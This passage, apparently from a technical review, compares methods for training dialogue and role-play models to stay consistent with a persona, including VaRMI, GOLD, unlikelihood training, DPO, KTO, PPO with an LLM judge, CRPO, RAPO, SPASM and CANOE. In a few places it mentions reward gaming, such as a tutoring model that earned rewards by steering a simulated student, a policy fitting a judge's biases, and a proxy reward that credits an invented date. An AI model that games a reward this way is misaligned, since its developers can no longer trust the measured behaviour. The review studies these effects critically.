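The weight is needed because reinforcement learning aims to raise the average reward of the policy's own replies, but these replies came from other people. Suppose the set contains equal numbers of the 40-year-old reply (+1) and the 50-year-old reply (−1), but the policy would give the first 30% of the time and the second 70%. The average reward is 0 in the set but −0.4 for the policy. An importance weight corrects for this difference by dividing the policy's probability of a reply by the reply's frequency in the data. The weights are 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 × (−1) = −0.4, which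 matches the policy's average.

The weight for a longer reply is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it can become very large or very small. For a reply of 20 tokens, the weight is 38 if every ratio is 1.2 and 0.01 if every ratio is 0.8. A few replies would then dominate training. Shea and Yu, like Pang and He, therefore use only the ratio for the current token. This makes the estimate biased, meaning wrong on average, but much less noisy. Systems that train large language models also accept some bias to reduce noise when they cap the weights, a technique that Lambert calls crucial for stability.

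Another problem is that nobody knows how likely PersonaChat's workers were to write a given token. Pang and He's algorithm, GOLD, assumes that every example in the data was equally likely. The ratio's denominator is then constant, so the weight is the policy's current probability for the token. Shea and Yu tried GOLD's weighting and their own method, VaRMI (Variance-Reducing MLE-Initialized importance sampling, where MLE is the standard supervised objective). VaRMI uses the current probability for bad replies but sets the weight to 1 for good ones.

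The effect is easiest to see in the push that one update gives to a token's internal score, which is reward × weight × (1 − p) for a token with probability p:

| Current probability | Good reply, GOLD | Good reply, VaRMI | Bad reply, GOLD or VaRMI | Bad reply, no weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | +0.09 | +0.90 | −0.09 | −0.90 |
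| 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.99 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

The last column shows why bad replies need a weight. Without one, the push gets stronger as the token becomes rarer. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) show in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that training can then always improve its objective by making a bad reply even less likely, which eventually ruins the model. When they trained Llama 3 8B this way on school mathematics, it improved at first but later gave mostly unusable answers.

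GOLD and VaRMI differ only in how they treat good replies. A model trained with GOLD learns slowly from good tokens to which it assigns low probability, while one trained with VaRMI learns fastest from those tokens. Pang and He designed GOLD for datasets containing only good examples, where concentrating on the ones the model already finds likely makes its output more reliable. They deliberately avoided negative rewards, so Shea and Yu's use of GOLD with negative rewards was new.

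Because BlenderBot 3 had already learned from PersonaChat, Shea and Yu assume that it gives good replies about the same probability as the people who wrote them. The true ratio would then be about 1, which is the weight VaRMI uses. Where this assumption is false, VaRMI imitates the good replies in the set, including ones the policy would rarely write, instead of estimating how to raise the policy's own average reward. Fixing the weight at 1 reduces noise but introduces this bias.

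The evidence that VaRMI reduces noise is weak. Shea and Yu measured the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and found that it averaged 3.81 for GOLD's weights and 1.91 for VaRMI's. But VaRMI fixes the weight at 1 for good replies, which made up about half of the data, so the average had to fall by about half. The measurement doesn't show how much noise remains in the updates.

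Le Roux and colleagues provide better support for the general design. Their method also gives good examples a weight of 1 and reduces the weight of bad ones as the model becomes less likely to produce them. In their mathematics experiments, training stayed stable, and using the bad examples this way worked substantially better than training on the good ones alone.

### The ranking test

Shea and Yu then repeated the test in which BlenderBot 3 ranks 31 possible replies to each of 542 dialogues. The table gives the percentage of dialogues in which each kind of reply came first:

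| Version | The human's reply | Entails the persona | Neutral | Contradicts the persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 26.6 | 29.5 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 30.4 | 10.9 | 31.2 |
| GOLD | 37.5 | 37.3 | 5.4 | 19.9 |
| VaRMI | 37.6 | 37.6 | 4.4 | 20.3 |

Both offline methods cut contradictory first choices by about a third. The two methods differed by 0.4 points, or about two dialogues. The online version did not differ significantly from the original on any measure.

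The fall in neutral choices is less clearly an improvement. Every human reply in this test entails a persona fact, so the test favors a model that talks about its persona. But the offline methods also made the chatbot better at telling entailing replies from contradicting ones. Both trained versions chose entailing replies nearly twice as often as contradicting ones, while the chatbot chose the two about equally often before this training.

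GOLD did this even though it raised the chatbot's loss on consistent replies as well as contradictory ones. The loss on contradictory replies rose more, and ranking depends on the difference between the two losses. Pang and He saw something similar when they used GOLD to train models to write questions about a passage. The models became worse at predicting the human-written questions word by word, but they wrote better questions.

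The test is limited because it measures to which ready-made sentence the model gives the highest probability, not what the model would write. The test and training labels also both come from Dialogue NLI, so some of the gain may come from learning that dataset's loose definition of entailment. However, human testers rated both trained versions as more consistent than the original, though GOLD's conversations were of lower quality.

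### Whether the online baseline was a fair test

Shea and Yu based the online version on the method of Song and colleagues, but trained the consistency classifier on Multi-Genre NLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, instead of the Dialogue NLI dataset that Song and colleagues had used. They also removed the naturalness reward because Song and colleagues had found that consistency was higher without it.

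The choice of classifier put the online version at a disadvantage, because the offline methods learned from the same kind of labels that the test used and the online version didn't. The classifier that Welleck and colleagues trained on image captions transferred badly to Dialogue NLI, but Nie and colleagues' results suggest that Multi-Genre NLI, which is more varied, transfers better. On a balanced set of conversations between people and chatbots, a classifier trained on Multi-Genre NLI and the captions was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 75.3% for one trained on Dialogue NLI. The reward was therefore probably of some use.

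Removing the naturalness reward is easier to defend, since the ranking test doesn't measure quality. But without that reward, the model could have drifted away from the kind of human-written sentences it had to rank. The paper also doesn't report how long the online version trained or how many replies it sampled.

The results therefore show that offline training works, but they don't establish that online training fails. A fairer comparison would give the online version a Dialogue NLI classifier and the same amount of computing time. Supervised training on the good replies alone would also be a useful baseline, because it would show how much the penalties contributed.

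### Methods without a policy gradient

Researchers have several other ways to discourage contradictions, which mainly differ in the data they need:

| Method | What it needs | What it can penalize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikelihood training | Acceptable and contradictory replies, with labels | The kinds of contradiction in the data |
| Re-ranking | A contradiction detector and several candidates for every reply | Anything the detector catches, if there is a better candidate |
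| Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) | A better and a worse reply to the same context | Whatever makes the worse reply worse |
| Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) | Single replies labelled good or bad | Whatever the "bad" label covers |
| Supervised training on consistent dialogues | Good dialogues only | Nothing directly |

**Unlikelihood training** keeps the ordinary loss for acceptable replies and adds a second loss for contradictory ones. For each token of a contradictory reply, the added loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token, so the loss is large for likely tokens and close to zero for unlikely ones. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied this to Dialogue NLI. The test gave a model a sentence and two possible continuations, one of which contradicted it, and compared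 the probabilities the model assigned to them. When the other continuation was neutral, the model rated it more likely than the contradiction only 18% of the time before the training and 78% after. With whole dialogues instead of single sentences, the figure rose from 36.8% to 69.8%. The model still predicted ordinary conversation almost as well as before.

In one example, the speaker loves watching sports but does "not like running". The original model assigned a slightly higher probability to "I love running" than to "I despise running". After training, it assigned a much higher probability to the second. However, this experiment also measured only the probabilities of prewritten sentences.

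Shea and Yu criticize unlikelihood training for penalizing individual tokens, which they say can make replies incoherent, whereas their own method, VaRMI, is based on a judgment of the whole reply. The methods differ less than this suggests, because both use one label for the whole reply and then update each of its tokens. Unlikelihood training lowers the internal score of a token with probability p by p, and VaRMI lowers it by p × (1 − p), which is almost the same when p is small. They differ most on tokens with a probability close to 1. In "i'm 50 years old", the word "old" might have a probability of 0.99 after "years", so unlikelihood training would lower its score by 0.99 and VaRMI by only 0.01. That could explain the incoherence, because the most probable words are often the ones that grammar requires.

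They also object that unlikelihood training treats neutral and entailing replies as equally good. But a neutral reply is usually consistent, and treating the two alike doesn't train the model to keep bringing up its persona. No one has yet shown which approach is better, since Shea and Yu left unlikelihood training out of their comparison.

**Re-ranking** leaves the dialogue model unchanged and uses a detector to choose among its candidate replies. Welleck and colleagues subtract a penalty from each candidate's score:

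new score = old score − λ × (top score − k-th score) × contradiction score

With λ = 1 and k = 10, if the detector gives the top candidate a contradiction probability of 1, that candidate's score drops to that of the tenth. In live conversations, the share of messages that human partners marked as contradictions fell from 25% to 16%, after adjusting for how strict each partner was.

Nie and colleagues re-ranked replies that the first BlenderBot had written itself. Half of the test contexts came from points where a chatbot had contradicted itself, so the error rates are higher than in normal use:

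| Candidates | Flagged by the detector | Judged contradictory by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 from beam search, original order | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| 10 from beam search, re-ranked | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Random sampling, no re-ranking | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| 40 random samples, re-ranked | 1.1% | 25.6% |

Beam search, which looks for the most probable replies, produces candidates that mostly reword each other, so if one contradicts the conversation, the rest tend to as well. Random samples vary more, and the detector almost always found one it accepted. But people still found contradictions in a quarter of those replies, so the detector overestimated how consistent they were.

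Re-ranking tolerates false alarms well. In ordinary conversations, only 24% of this detector's warnings were correct, though it caught 74% of the contradictions. If it were used as a reward, it would often penalize good replies, but in re-ranking a false alarm only means choosing another candidate. The main drawback is that the chatbot must generate dozens of candidates and check each one every time it replies.

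**DPO** trains on pairs of replies to the same context, and it needs no separate reward model. Let A be the log of how many times more likely the preferred reply is under the model in training than under the original model, and B the same for the rejected reply. The loss is

−log σ(β × (A − B))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how strongly the model responds. Before training, A and B are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the 40-year-old reply becomes twice as likely and the 50-year-old reply half as likely. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

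But the loss would also be 0.63 if the 40-year-old reply became half as likely and the 50-year-old reply an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the gap between the two changes. Le Roux and colleagues point out this weakness. The model could learn to avoid both replies and say something else, which might be worse than either.

The behavior DPO penalizes depends on the rejected replies. To see how this choice affects simulated counselors, *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) trains them with rejected replies that all give in to a client who resists change, all confront the client, or are a mix of the two.

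For persona dialogue, *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the human's reply as the preferred one and a reply the model generated without seeing the persona as the rejected one. The rejected reply may contradict the persona by accident, but it is often just generic. The training therefore mostly teaches the model to use its persona, and penalizes contradictions only when a rejected reply contains one.

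With Llama 3.1 8B, the DPO stage raised the consistency score from 0.641 to 0.909. This result is hard to interpret because the score, like the automatic measure of Mesgar and colleagues, subtracts contradictions from entailments, so mentioning more facts can raise it. The researchers also used this score to decide when to stop training. Choosing rejected replies that contradict the persona would test consistency more directly.

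KTO learns from individual replies rather than pairs. It raises or lowers each reply's probability according to its label, again relative to the original model. Shea and Yu's 42,000 replies are already in the right form for KTO. Online training may still be worth the extra effort, since Abdulhai and colleagues got more robust consistency from PPO than from KTO.

**Supervised training on consistent dialogues** aims to improve the training examples instead of penalizing errors. In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct write about 15,000 conversations. For each one, the model first wrote all the user's questions, following one of nine types of interaction, such as solving a problem or teaching a subject. It then wrote all the answers together so that early answers would fit the later questions.

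They fine-tuned three small models on these conversations and on four existing datasets. Two LLM judges scored the replies for consistency from 1 to 10:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best existing dataset | ConsistentChat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.36 | 7.10 | 7.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.87 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.42 | 6.34 | 6.65 |

The paper reports a 20–30% improvement in consistency, but the gain over the best existing dataset is only 3–5%. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the ready-made chat version of the first model, scored 7.63, higher than the version trained on ConsistentChat.

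Filtering out inconsistent dialogues may matter more than writing highly consistent ones. Chen and colleagues sorted an existing dataset by consistency and trained Llama 3.1 8B on different subsets. The model scored 5.33 when trained on the least consistent dialogues, 6.55 when trained on a random selection and 6.70 when trained on the most consistent.

These scores are a poor measure of contradictions, because the judges' instructions defined consistency as "flow, coherence, and adherence to the main topic". In one role-play, a husband says he will "finish off this cat" while his wife does something fun with the children. A model trained on one of the other datasets then replies as the husband, "I'm afraid I don't see any cats around here, love", and suggests a picnic. The judge gave this reply 6 out of 10, credited it with "character consistency", and complained that the change of subject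 was somewhat abrupt.

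## Rewarding consistency over a whole conversation

The training methods described so far score one reply at a time, usually in a conversation that people wrote. In use, a model writes half of the conversation itself. If a simulated patient mentions a sister in its third reply, its ninth reply must not contradict that. A model trained only on conversations written by people gets little training in staying consistent with its own earlier replies.

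Abdulhai and colleagues therefore trained models on whole conversations. The state is the persona plus everything either speaker has said, each action is a complete reply, and an LLM judge scores every reply. Scoring each turn makes it easier to locate a mistake. With a single score at the end, one contradiction would count against every reply, including the good ones.

The trained models play users rather than assistants. Developers use simulated students and patients to train and test assistants because data from real ones is costly and hard to collect. Normally they train only the assistant, but a simulated user that behaves inconsistently can spoil that training. In earlier work on tutoring, a teacher model could earn rewards by persuading the simulated student to switch to a learning style that was easier to teach.

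### Three scores for a conversation

Let P be the persona, r₁ … r_T the simulated user's replies in order, and J(x, y) the judge's verdict, which is 1 if y is consistent with x and 0 if it isn't. The simplest score, prompt-to-line consistency, is the share of replies that agree with the persona:

prompt-to-line = (1 / T) × Σ J(P, rₜ), for t from 1 to T

Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with the same speaker's earlier replies:

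line-to-line = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ min J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T, with the minimum taken over all i < t

A reply's score is the minimum of its scores against each earlier reply, so it scores 1 only if it conflicts with none of them. In practice, the judge receives the conversation so far and lists the lines that conflict with the new reply. Checking ten replies this way takes nine calls to the judge instead of 45 pairwise comparisons.

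Suppose a simulated patient gives ten replies, denies having any drug allergies in the second, and describes a severe reaction to penicillin in the eighth. The first reply has nothing earlier to contradict, so only the other nine count. Eight of them pass, so the line-to-line score is 8/9, or 0.89. With thirty replies and the same single contradiction, it would be 0.97. Despite these high scores, the contradiction could ruin the exercise for a trainee doctor. The share of conversations with no contradiction would be a stricter measure.

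The third score uses questions. The judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, each with a correct answer aₖ. At each turn t, the simulated user answers all of them, and the judge checks each answer âₜₖ:

Q&A consistency = (1 / (T × K)) × Σ J(aₖ, âₜₖ), over all T turns and K questions

For example, ten turns and five questions give 50 answers, and if 43 are right, the score is 0.86. This can reveal a change in the character that isn't obvious from any single line. However, the model is given its persona again when it answers, so it could pass the quiz and still contradict the persona in conversation. Zhu and Yuan's models, which could usually restate a requirement they had just violated, would do well on such a quiz.

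A model can score well on one of the three measures and poorly on another. One persona is Ethan, who grew up in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, and works on sustainability at a brewery. The model playing him says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue, then describes rappelling down a cliff to save a hiker. The judge flagged those two replies out of five, for a prompt-to-line score of 0.6. But the replies are consistent with each other, so the line-to-line score wouldn't reflect the problem. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect this is why, in longer conversations, two of their models scored lower on prompt-to-line consistency but higher on line-to-line consistency.

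### The patient, the student and the chat partner

The researchers built three tasks. In the open conversation task, two characters with long life stories like Ethan's get to know each other. In the education task, a teacher explains a topic to a student who has one of 27 learning styles, such as wanting every idea told as a short story. In the mental health task, a therapist talks to a patient, such as Alex, a 34-year-old IT technician with severe imposter syndrome who credits every success to luck. The student should keep to the stated learning style, and the patient shouldn't recover after a few kind words.

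Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B) first produced about 39,000 lines of dialogue, in conversations of 10 to 60 lines. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, was the judge. The researchers then fine-tuned the 8B Llama model in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the lines that the three models had written.
- KTO started from the supervised model and used the same lines, with the judge's scores rounded to "good" or "bad".
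- PPO also started from the supervised model, but had it hold new conversations and rewarded each reply for prompt-to-line consistency.

PPO limits how far each round of training can move the model. It divides each token's new probability by its old one, and once this ratio passes a cap such as 1.2, making a good token more likely brings no further benefit. With a cap of 1.2, if a good token starts the round with a probability of 30%, increases are rewarded only up to 36%.

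Supervised training took about half an hour for each task, KTO took five hours, and PPO, the online method, took ten. PPO also needed separate processors to run the 70-billion-parameter judge.

### How much the reward added

The prompt-to-line scores were:

| Task | Before training | Supervised | KTO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Education | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
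| Mental health | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that PPO increased consistency relative to the original model by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% in education and 37.6% in mental health. Inconsistency fell by larger percentages, 95%, 97% and 72% respectively. In open conversation, the share of inconsistent replies fell from 38.1% to 1.9%. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in inconsistency as "over 55%", which is true of all three tasks but understates the reductions. That figure probably comes from the 58.5% increase in consistency.

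Almost none of the largest relative gain came from reinforcement learning. In open conversation, supervised training alone raised Llama's score to 0.980, and PPO added 0.001. Before training, Llama was the least consistent of the three small models at this task, with Gemma at 0.871 and Mistral at 0.955, so it could improve by imitating them. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the mental health task Llama got worse after imitating models that scored at least as well.

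Some of the imitated lines were also consistent because they were repetitive. In one conversation with a perfect score, a social work student named Anaís gives five replies, nearly all of which say that food brings people and cultures together, and she states very few facts that she could later contradict. Abdulhai and colleagues themselves link Llama's lower scores to its more varied dialogue.

The case for PPO therefore rests on the student and patient roles, where it beat supervised training by 0.168 and 0.343. The patient result is more impressive because using a bigger model didn't solve the problem. Llama 3.1 70B, the judge, scored only 0.639 when it played the patient, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.459. A judge-based reward depends on a model being better at recognizing an unconvincing patient than at playing a convincing one, and apparently the difference can be large.

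Staying consistent is still difficult in long conversations. The PPO-trained patient's score fell from 0.953 in 10-line conversations to 0.877 in 60-line ones, although the paper describes PPO's consistency as stable or improving with length. At 0.877, nearly four of the patient's 30 replies would conflict with the persona. The untrained patient's score fell further, from 0.738 to 0.571.

KTO's poor results are harder to interpret. KTO trained the model on a fixed set of lines, most of them written by other models, while PPO used feedback on the model's own mistakes. That may explain why KTO did worse than PPO, but not why it made the student and patient so much worse than the original model. Shea and Yu improved a chatbot's consistency with a fixed set of labelled replies, so the problem may lie in this particular set or its labels.

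The researchers tested the trained models in 40 new conversations but used ten existing personas, so the training data may have included those personas. They also report only prompt-to-line scores after training, so it is unknown whether PPO reduced contradictions between a model's own replies. Before training, the patient's line-to-line score was 0.681, meaning that nearly a third of its replies contradicted something it had already said.

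### How far to trust the judge

The 70B Llama model supplied the reward during PPO training and also gave the final scores, so some of the gain may come from fitting that model's scoring biases.

Some of the judge's verdicts contradict its explanations. One persona is a college student who learns by connecting history, art and science. In a lesson on Zeus, the student keeps asking about links to Greek tragedy and philosophy. According to the judge's explanations, all five replies fit the persona, but three of the explanations end in "YES", which the judge was instructed to use for replies that contradict the persona. The student scored 0.4, when the explanations would justify 1.0. The judge made the opposite error in a lesson on Napoleon, where it wrote that a reply contradicted the student's background but answered "NO", and the conversation got a perfect score.

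If such slips are common, 0.824 underestimates how consistent the untrained student was. PPO could also have increased the reward by training the student to use wording that the judge is less likely to mislabel, without making its replies more consistent.

The judge can also be too literal. Alex, the patient with imposter syndrome, says he feels he is on borrowed time and that one wrong move will bring everything crashing down. The judge marked this as inconsistent because Alex's persona says he attributes his success to luck, not that he fears catastrophe. Most people would probably consider his statement a good description of imposter syndrome. A reward based on such verdicts would push the patient towards repeating the persona's phrases.

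To compare the judge with people, Abdulhai and colleagues asked thirty annotators to rate lines from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), and counted 4 or more as consistent. They measured simple agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters because most lines are consistent, so two people who always answered "consistent" would agree every time without having judged anything. The paper's text and its tables give different averages:

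| | In the text | In the tables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge and people: agreement | 76.73% | 80.03% |
| Judge and people: kappa | 0.400 | 0.552 |
| People with each other: agreement | 69.16% | 72.91% |
| People with each other: kappa | 0.063 | 0.303 |

Both versions favor the judge, but they differ on how much the human annotators agreed with each other. A kappa of 0.063 would mean that they barely agreed beyond chance, which would make their ratings a poor standard, while a kappa of 0.303 would mean that they agreed somewhat.

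For the quiz in open conversation, the table reports 49.6% agreement between the judge and people, and a kappa of 0.504. Kappa can't be higher than the observed agreement, so the two numbers must come from different comparisons.

The researchers conclude that the judge is more reliable than the human raters. But if they compared it with the annotators' consensus, as their wording suggests, the comparison favored the judge, because it can make a judge look more reliable than people who are equally accurate. Suppose three people each label a line correctly 80% of the time, independently. Any two of them would agree on 68% of lines. A judge that is also right 80% of the time would agree with their majority vote on 74%, because the vote cancels some individual errors.

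Only 30 of the 75 lines that annotators rated came from fine-tuned models, ten for each task. The other 45 came from untrained models. The paper reports that human ratings corroborate PPO's improvement, but doesn't give a separate score for those 30 lines. The rise from 0.657 to 0.904 for the patient therefore depends on a judge whose ratings agreed fairly well with people's on untrained models' replies, but whose accuracy on the trained model's replies is unknown.

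### Changing GRPO for role-play

Research on role-playing models in 2026 has mostly used GRPO rather than PPO. Within each group of replies to one prompt, GRPO gives reply i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Both methods below score a single reply to an existing conversation, so they don't train a model to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. They change how GRPO turns scores into updates.

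*CRPO* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in scoring replies against their group average. Suppose all four replies in a group are out of character, with style scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the last two replies get an advantage of +1 and become more likely, even though they are bad.

CRPO (Character-centric Group Relative Policy Optimization) makes three changes. First, it separates the score for handling the situation from the score for style. It compares situation scores within the group, as GRPO does, but compares each style score with a running average for that character. If this character's replies have usually scored about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a reply scoring 0.2 gets a style advantage of −2. But elsewhere the paper describes comparing the style scores within the group after this step.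 Taken literally, that would cancel the effect of using the running average, because subtracting one number from every score and dividing by another doesn't affect how the scores compare with each other.

The second change makes CRPO's updates smaller when the model assigns similar probabilities to an in-character reply and a generic one. It also lets the model move further from its starting point for characters whose dialogue is harder to predict.

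The third adds to every group a generic reply that the model writes without seeing the character description. This reply should get a low style score and lower the group's average, so that in-character replies score further above it.

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on just 650 examples from CharacterBench, a role-playing benchmark, and tested it on the same benchmark. Its memory consistency score, out of 5, rose from 3.594 to 3.913 with GRPO and to 4.525 with CRPO. On one of the benchmark's measures of agreement with the character's attributes, GRPO lowered the score from 4.556 to 4.194, while CRPO raised it to 4.994.

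GRPO is a weak baseline here, though. Ordinary PPO scored 4.306 for memory consistency, and OAR, another variant of GRPO, scored 4.450. Separating the two scores seems to be the most useful of CRPO's changes, since memory consistency dropped to 4.150 without it, but only to 4.444 without the generic reply.

The reward checks whether the model's written reasoning identifies what to focus on, such as memory, and how closely the reply overlaps with a reference answer. It does not include a contradiction detector. In one example, Xiaoming, a young woman from Ho Chi Minh City, has already said she has no holidays. The user asks why she has no time and suggests that her schedule is flexible. The CRPO model names memory as its focus, recalls the earlier line, and replies that she has no holidays and works every day. The OAR model replies that her business is flexible but she has to work a lot.

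The researchers count the second reply as a hallucination. This seems harsh, since someone can choose her hours and never take a day off. The benchmark's reference answer begins "Freedom comes at a price", which also implies that she has some flexibility. Still, writing down the relevant fact before replying is a sensible way to avoid contradicting it.

### Giving more weight to words that depend on the persona

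GRPO also gives every token in a reply equal credit. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to identify the tokens that depend on the character.

Their method, RAPO (Role-Aware Policy Optimization), runs the model twice over each reply, once with the character profile and once without it. At every token it compares the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

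s = entropy without the profile − entropy with the profile

After "i am", a model without the car salesman's profile might assign equal probability to twenty ages, which gives an entropy of ln 20, or about 3. With the profile, it might assign almost all the probability to "40", so its entropy is close to 0 and s is about 3. After "i can tell you about", the profile has little effect on the probabilities for the next word, so s is near 0.

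RAPO treats a token as specific to the role if the absolute value of s is at least 0.1. It multiplies that token's update by up to 1.2 in replies with above-average rewards and by as little as 0.9 in replies with below-average rewards. Xu and colleagues reduce the penalty so that the model keeps trying distinctive behavior.

This is a reasonable way to encourage character, but it is backwards for factual errors. Suppose the model writes "i am 50" and the reply gets a low reward. The age depends heavily on the profile, so RAPO reduces the penalty on "50", the one word that was wrong, and leaves the full penalty on the harmless words around it. The effect is only 10%, but a method aimed at contradictions would penalize the wrong word more than the words around it.

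Entropy can also miss a token that depends entirely on the profile. If the model assigns all its probability to one name without the profile and to a different name with it, the entropy is zero in both cases, so s is also zero. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

An LLM judge provided most of the reward, and consistency with the character was one of four criteria in its score for the answer. Unlike Abdulhai and colleagues, they used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, to score their main benchmark, CoSER. Its scores for storyline consistency were:

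| Model | Before training | GRPO | RAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.01 | 55.60 | 55.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.09 | 53.27 | 55.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.39 | 52.99 | 53.94 |

Either kind of training produced most of the gain, while RAPO's weights changed scores by only −0.2 to +2.5 points. Some of the gain may come from written reasoning, because the trained models wrote about the scene and the character's feelings before replying and the untrained ones didn't.

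RAPO's gains in consistency were even smaller on other benchmarks. On CharacterBench, the Qwen2.5-7B model scored 3.77 for memory with either method. On CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark, GRPO lowered the untrained model's consistency score from 3.56 to 3.20, while RAPO raised it only to 3.58. Five human judges preferred RAPO's conversations to those from the other reinforcement learning methods 55% to 60% of the time, but they were rating the overall portrayal, not consistency alone.

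### Measuring drift with fixed questions

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) ask the simulated person the same three questions before the conversation and at set points during it, so no judge has to decide whether each reply fits the persona. They ask what values guide the person's decisions, how the person copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates them at this stage of life. The questions go to a separate copy of the model, so the answers don't affect the conversation.

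An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Drift at turn t is

drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the answer at turn t and the answer before the conversation

Higher values mean the two answers differ more. The quiz used by Abdulhai and colleagues has a correct answer for each question, while this method compares the speaker's answers only with its own earlier ones. A model that misunderstood its persona from the beginning would show no drift.

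The method suits values and moods better than facts. "I have a brother and three sisters" and "I have a brother and four sisters" would probably have almost identical embeddings, so the method might miss the contradiction even if the question were about siblings. It could also count an answer as drift when the answer expressed the same values in quite different words.

Luo and Laban used the questions to test a fix that needs no training. When two models talk to each other, the usual labels in the transcript ("user" and "assistant") can confuse a model about which lines are its own. They relabelled the history for each model to show which lines were its own and which were its partner's. This significantly reduced drift in eight of nine combinations of model and question.

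It had a much clearer effect on echoing, in which one speaker takes on the other's role. Depending on the pair of models, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary labels, and in none with the new ones. An LLM judge still flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations. If the judge had been used as a reward, it would have penalized those conversations even though the annotators found no echoing in them.

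Echoing can also cause factual contradictions. In one conversation from Abdulhai and colleagues, a model plays Deborah, who lives in Fayetteville, West Virginia. Her partner praises the parks and trails of the Duluth area, and Deborah repeats the sentence word for word, as if she lived there too. She does it again in her next two replies, and her consistency score drops to 0.4. The prompt included the conversation as a transcript, so labeling more clearly which lines were the model's own might have prevented the error with little effort. It would be worth checking how much inconsistency remains with clearer labels before running ten hours of PPO.

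## Rewarding correct use of what the conversation contains

An LLM judge makes mistakes, and training can reinforce them. Researchers can avoid using a judge if they train on questions whose answers are already in the context. If a passage states that Super Mario comes from Japan and the question asks for his country of origin, a program can simply check whether the model answered "Japan". This check takes very little compute and gives the same result every time.

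But it measures only whether the model found and used one particular fact, which is narrower than consistency. The hope is that a model that learns to rely on its context for these questions will also rely on it elsewhere.

### Ten thousand questions from a database

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built the training method CANOE on this idea in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. They started with about 30,000 triples, such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan), from the public database Wikidata. For each triple, GPT-4o wrote a passage containing the fact and a question about it. The last item of the triple is the answer, so nobody had to label the data.

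The final training set has 10,000 questions with four kinds of context:

| Context | Questions | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straightforward | 2,000 | Find an answer that the passage states outright |
| Reasoning-required | 2,000 | Connect up to four facts |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Pick out the relevant text from up to three passages in random order |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Give the passage's answer even though it is false |

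To make the counterfactual contexts, the researchers replaced the true answer with a similar but wrong one. For example, if a passage says Super Mario comes from South Korea, the correct answer is "South Korea". Half of the questions in the set are counterfactual because a model could answer many of the others from memory. A model that ignored the passages would get every counterfactual question wrong, so it could answer at most half of the set correctly.

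### A reward for the long answer

The model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. For the original Super Mario passage, the long answer could be "Super Mario originated from Japan" and the short one "Japan". The reward has three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

reward = accuracy + proxy + format

Accuracy is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the correct one. Format is 1 if the reply marks its three parts properly. The proxy reward is for the long answer. Because a long answer can be phrased in too many ways to check by matching, the program replaces the passage with the long answer and has the model answer the question again. The proxy reward is 1 if the new short answer is correct.

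Suppose the passage says that Super Mario comes from South Korea and gives no dates. Three possible long answers would score as follows:

| Long answer | Likely new short answer | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Super Mario originated from South Korea." | South Korea | 1 |
| "Super Mario is a famous video game character." | Japan, from memory | 0 |
| "Super Mario originated from South Korea in 1995." | South Korea | 1 |

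The third answer invents a date and still gets full marks, because the proxy only tests whether the answer preserves the requested fact. The second would also have passed if the passage had been true, since the model could have supplied "Japan" from memory. The proxy is therefore a real test of the long answer only because the passages are counterfactual. Without this reward, the model learned to copy fragments of the passage even when asked for a summary.

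Si and colleagues trained with GRPO, using seven replies to each question. The format reward soon has little effect, because GRPO compares each reply's reward with the group's average and nearly every reply earns it. By the end of training, Llama 3 8B earned the format reward 99.4% of the time, the accuracy reward 70.3% and the proxy reward 66.1%.

### How much CANOE improved the model

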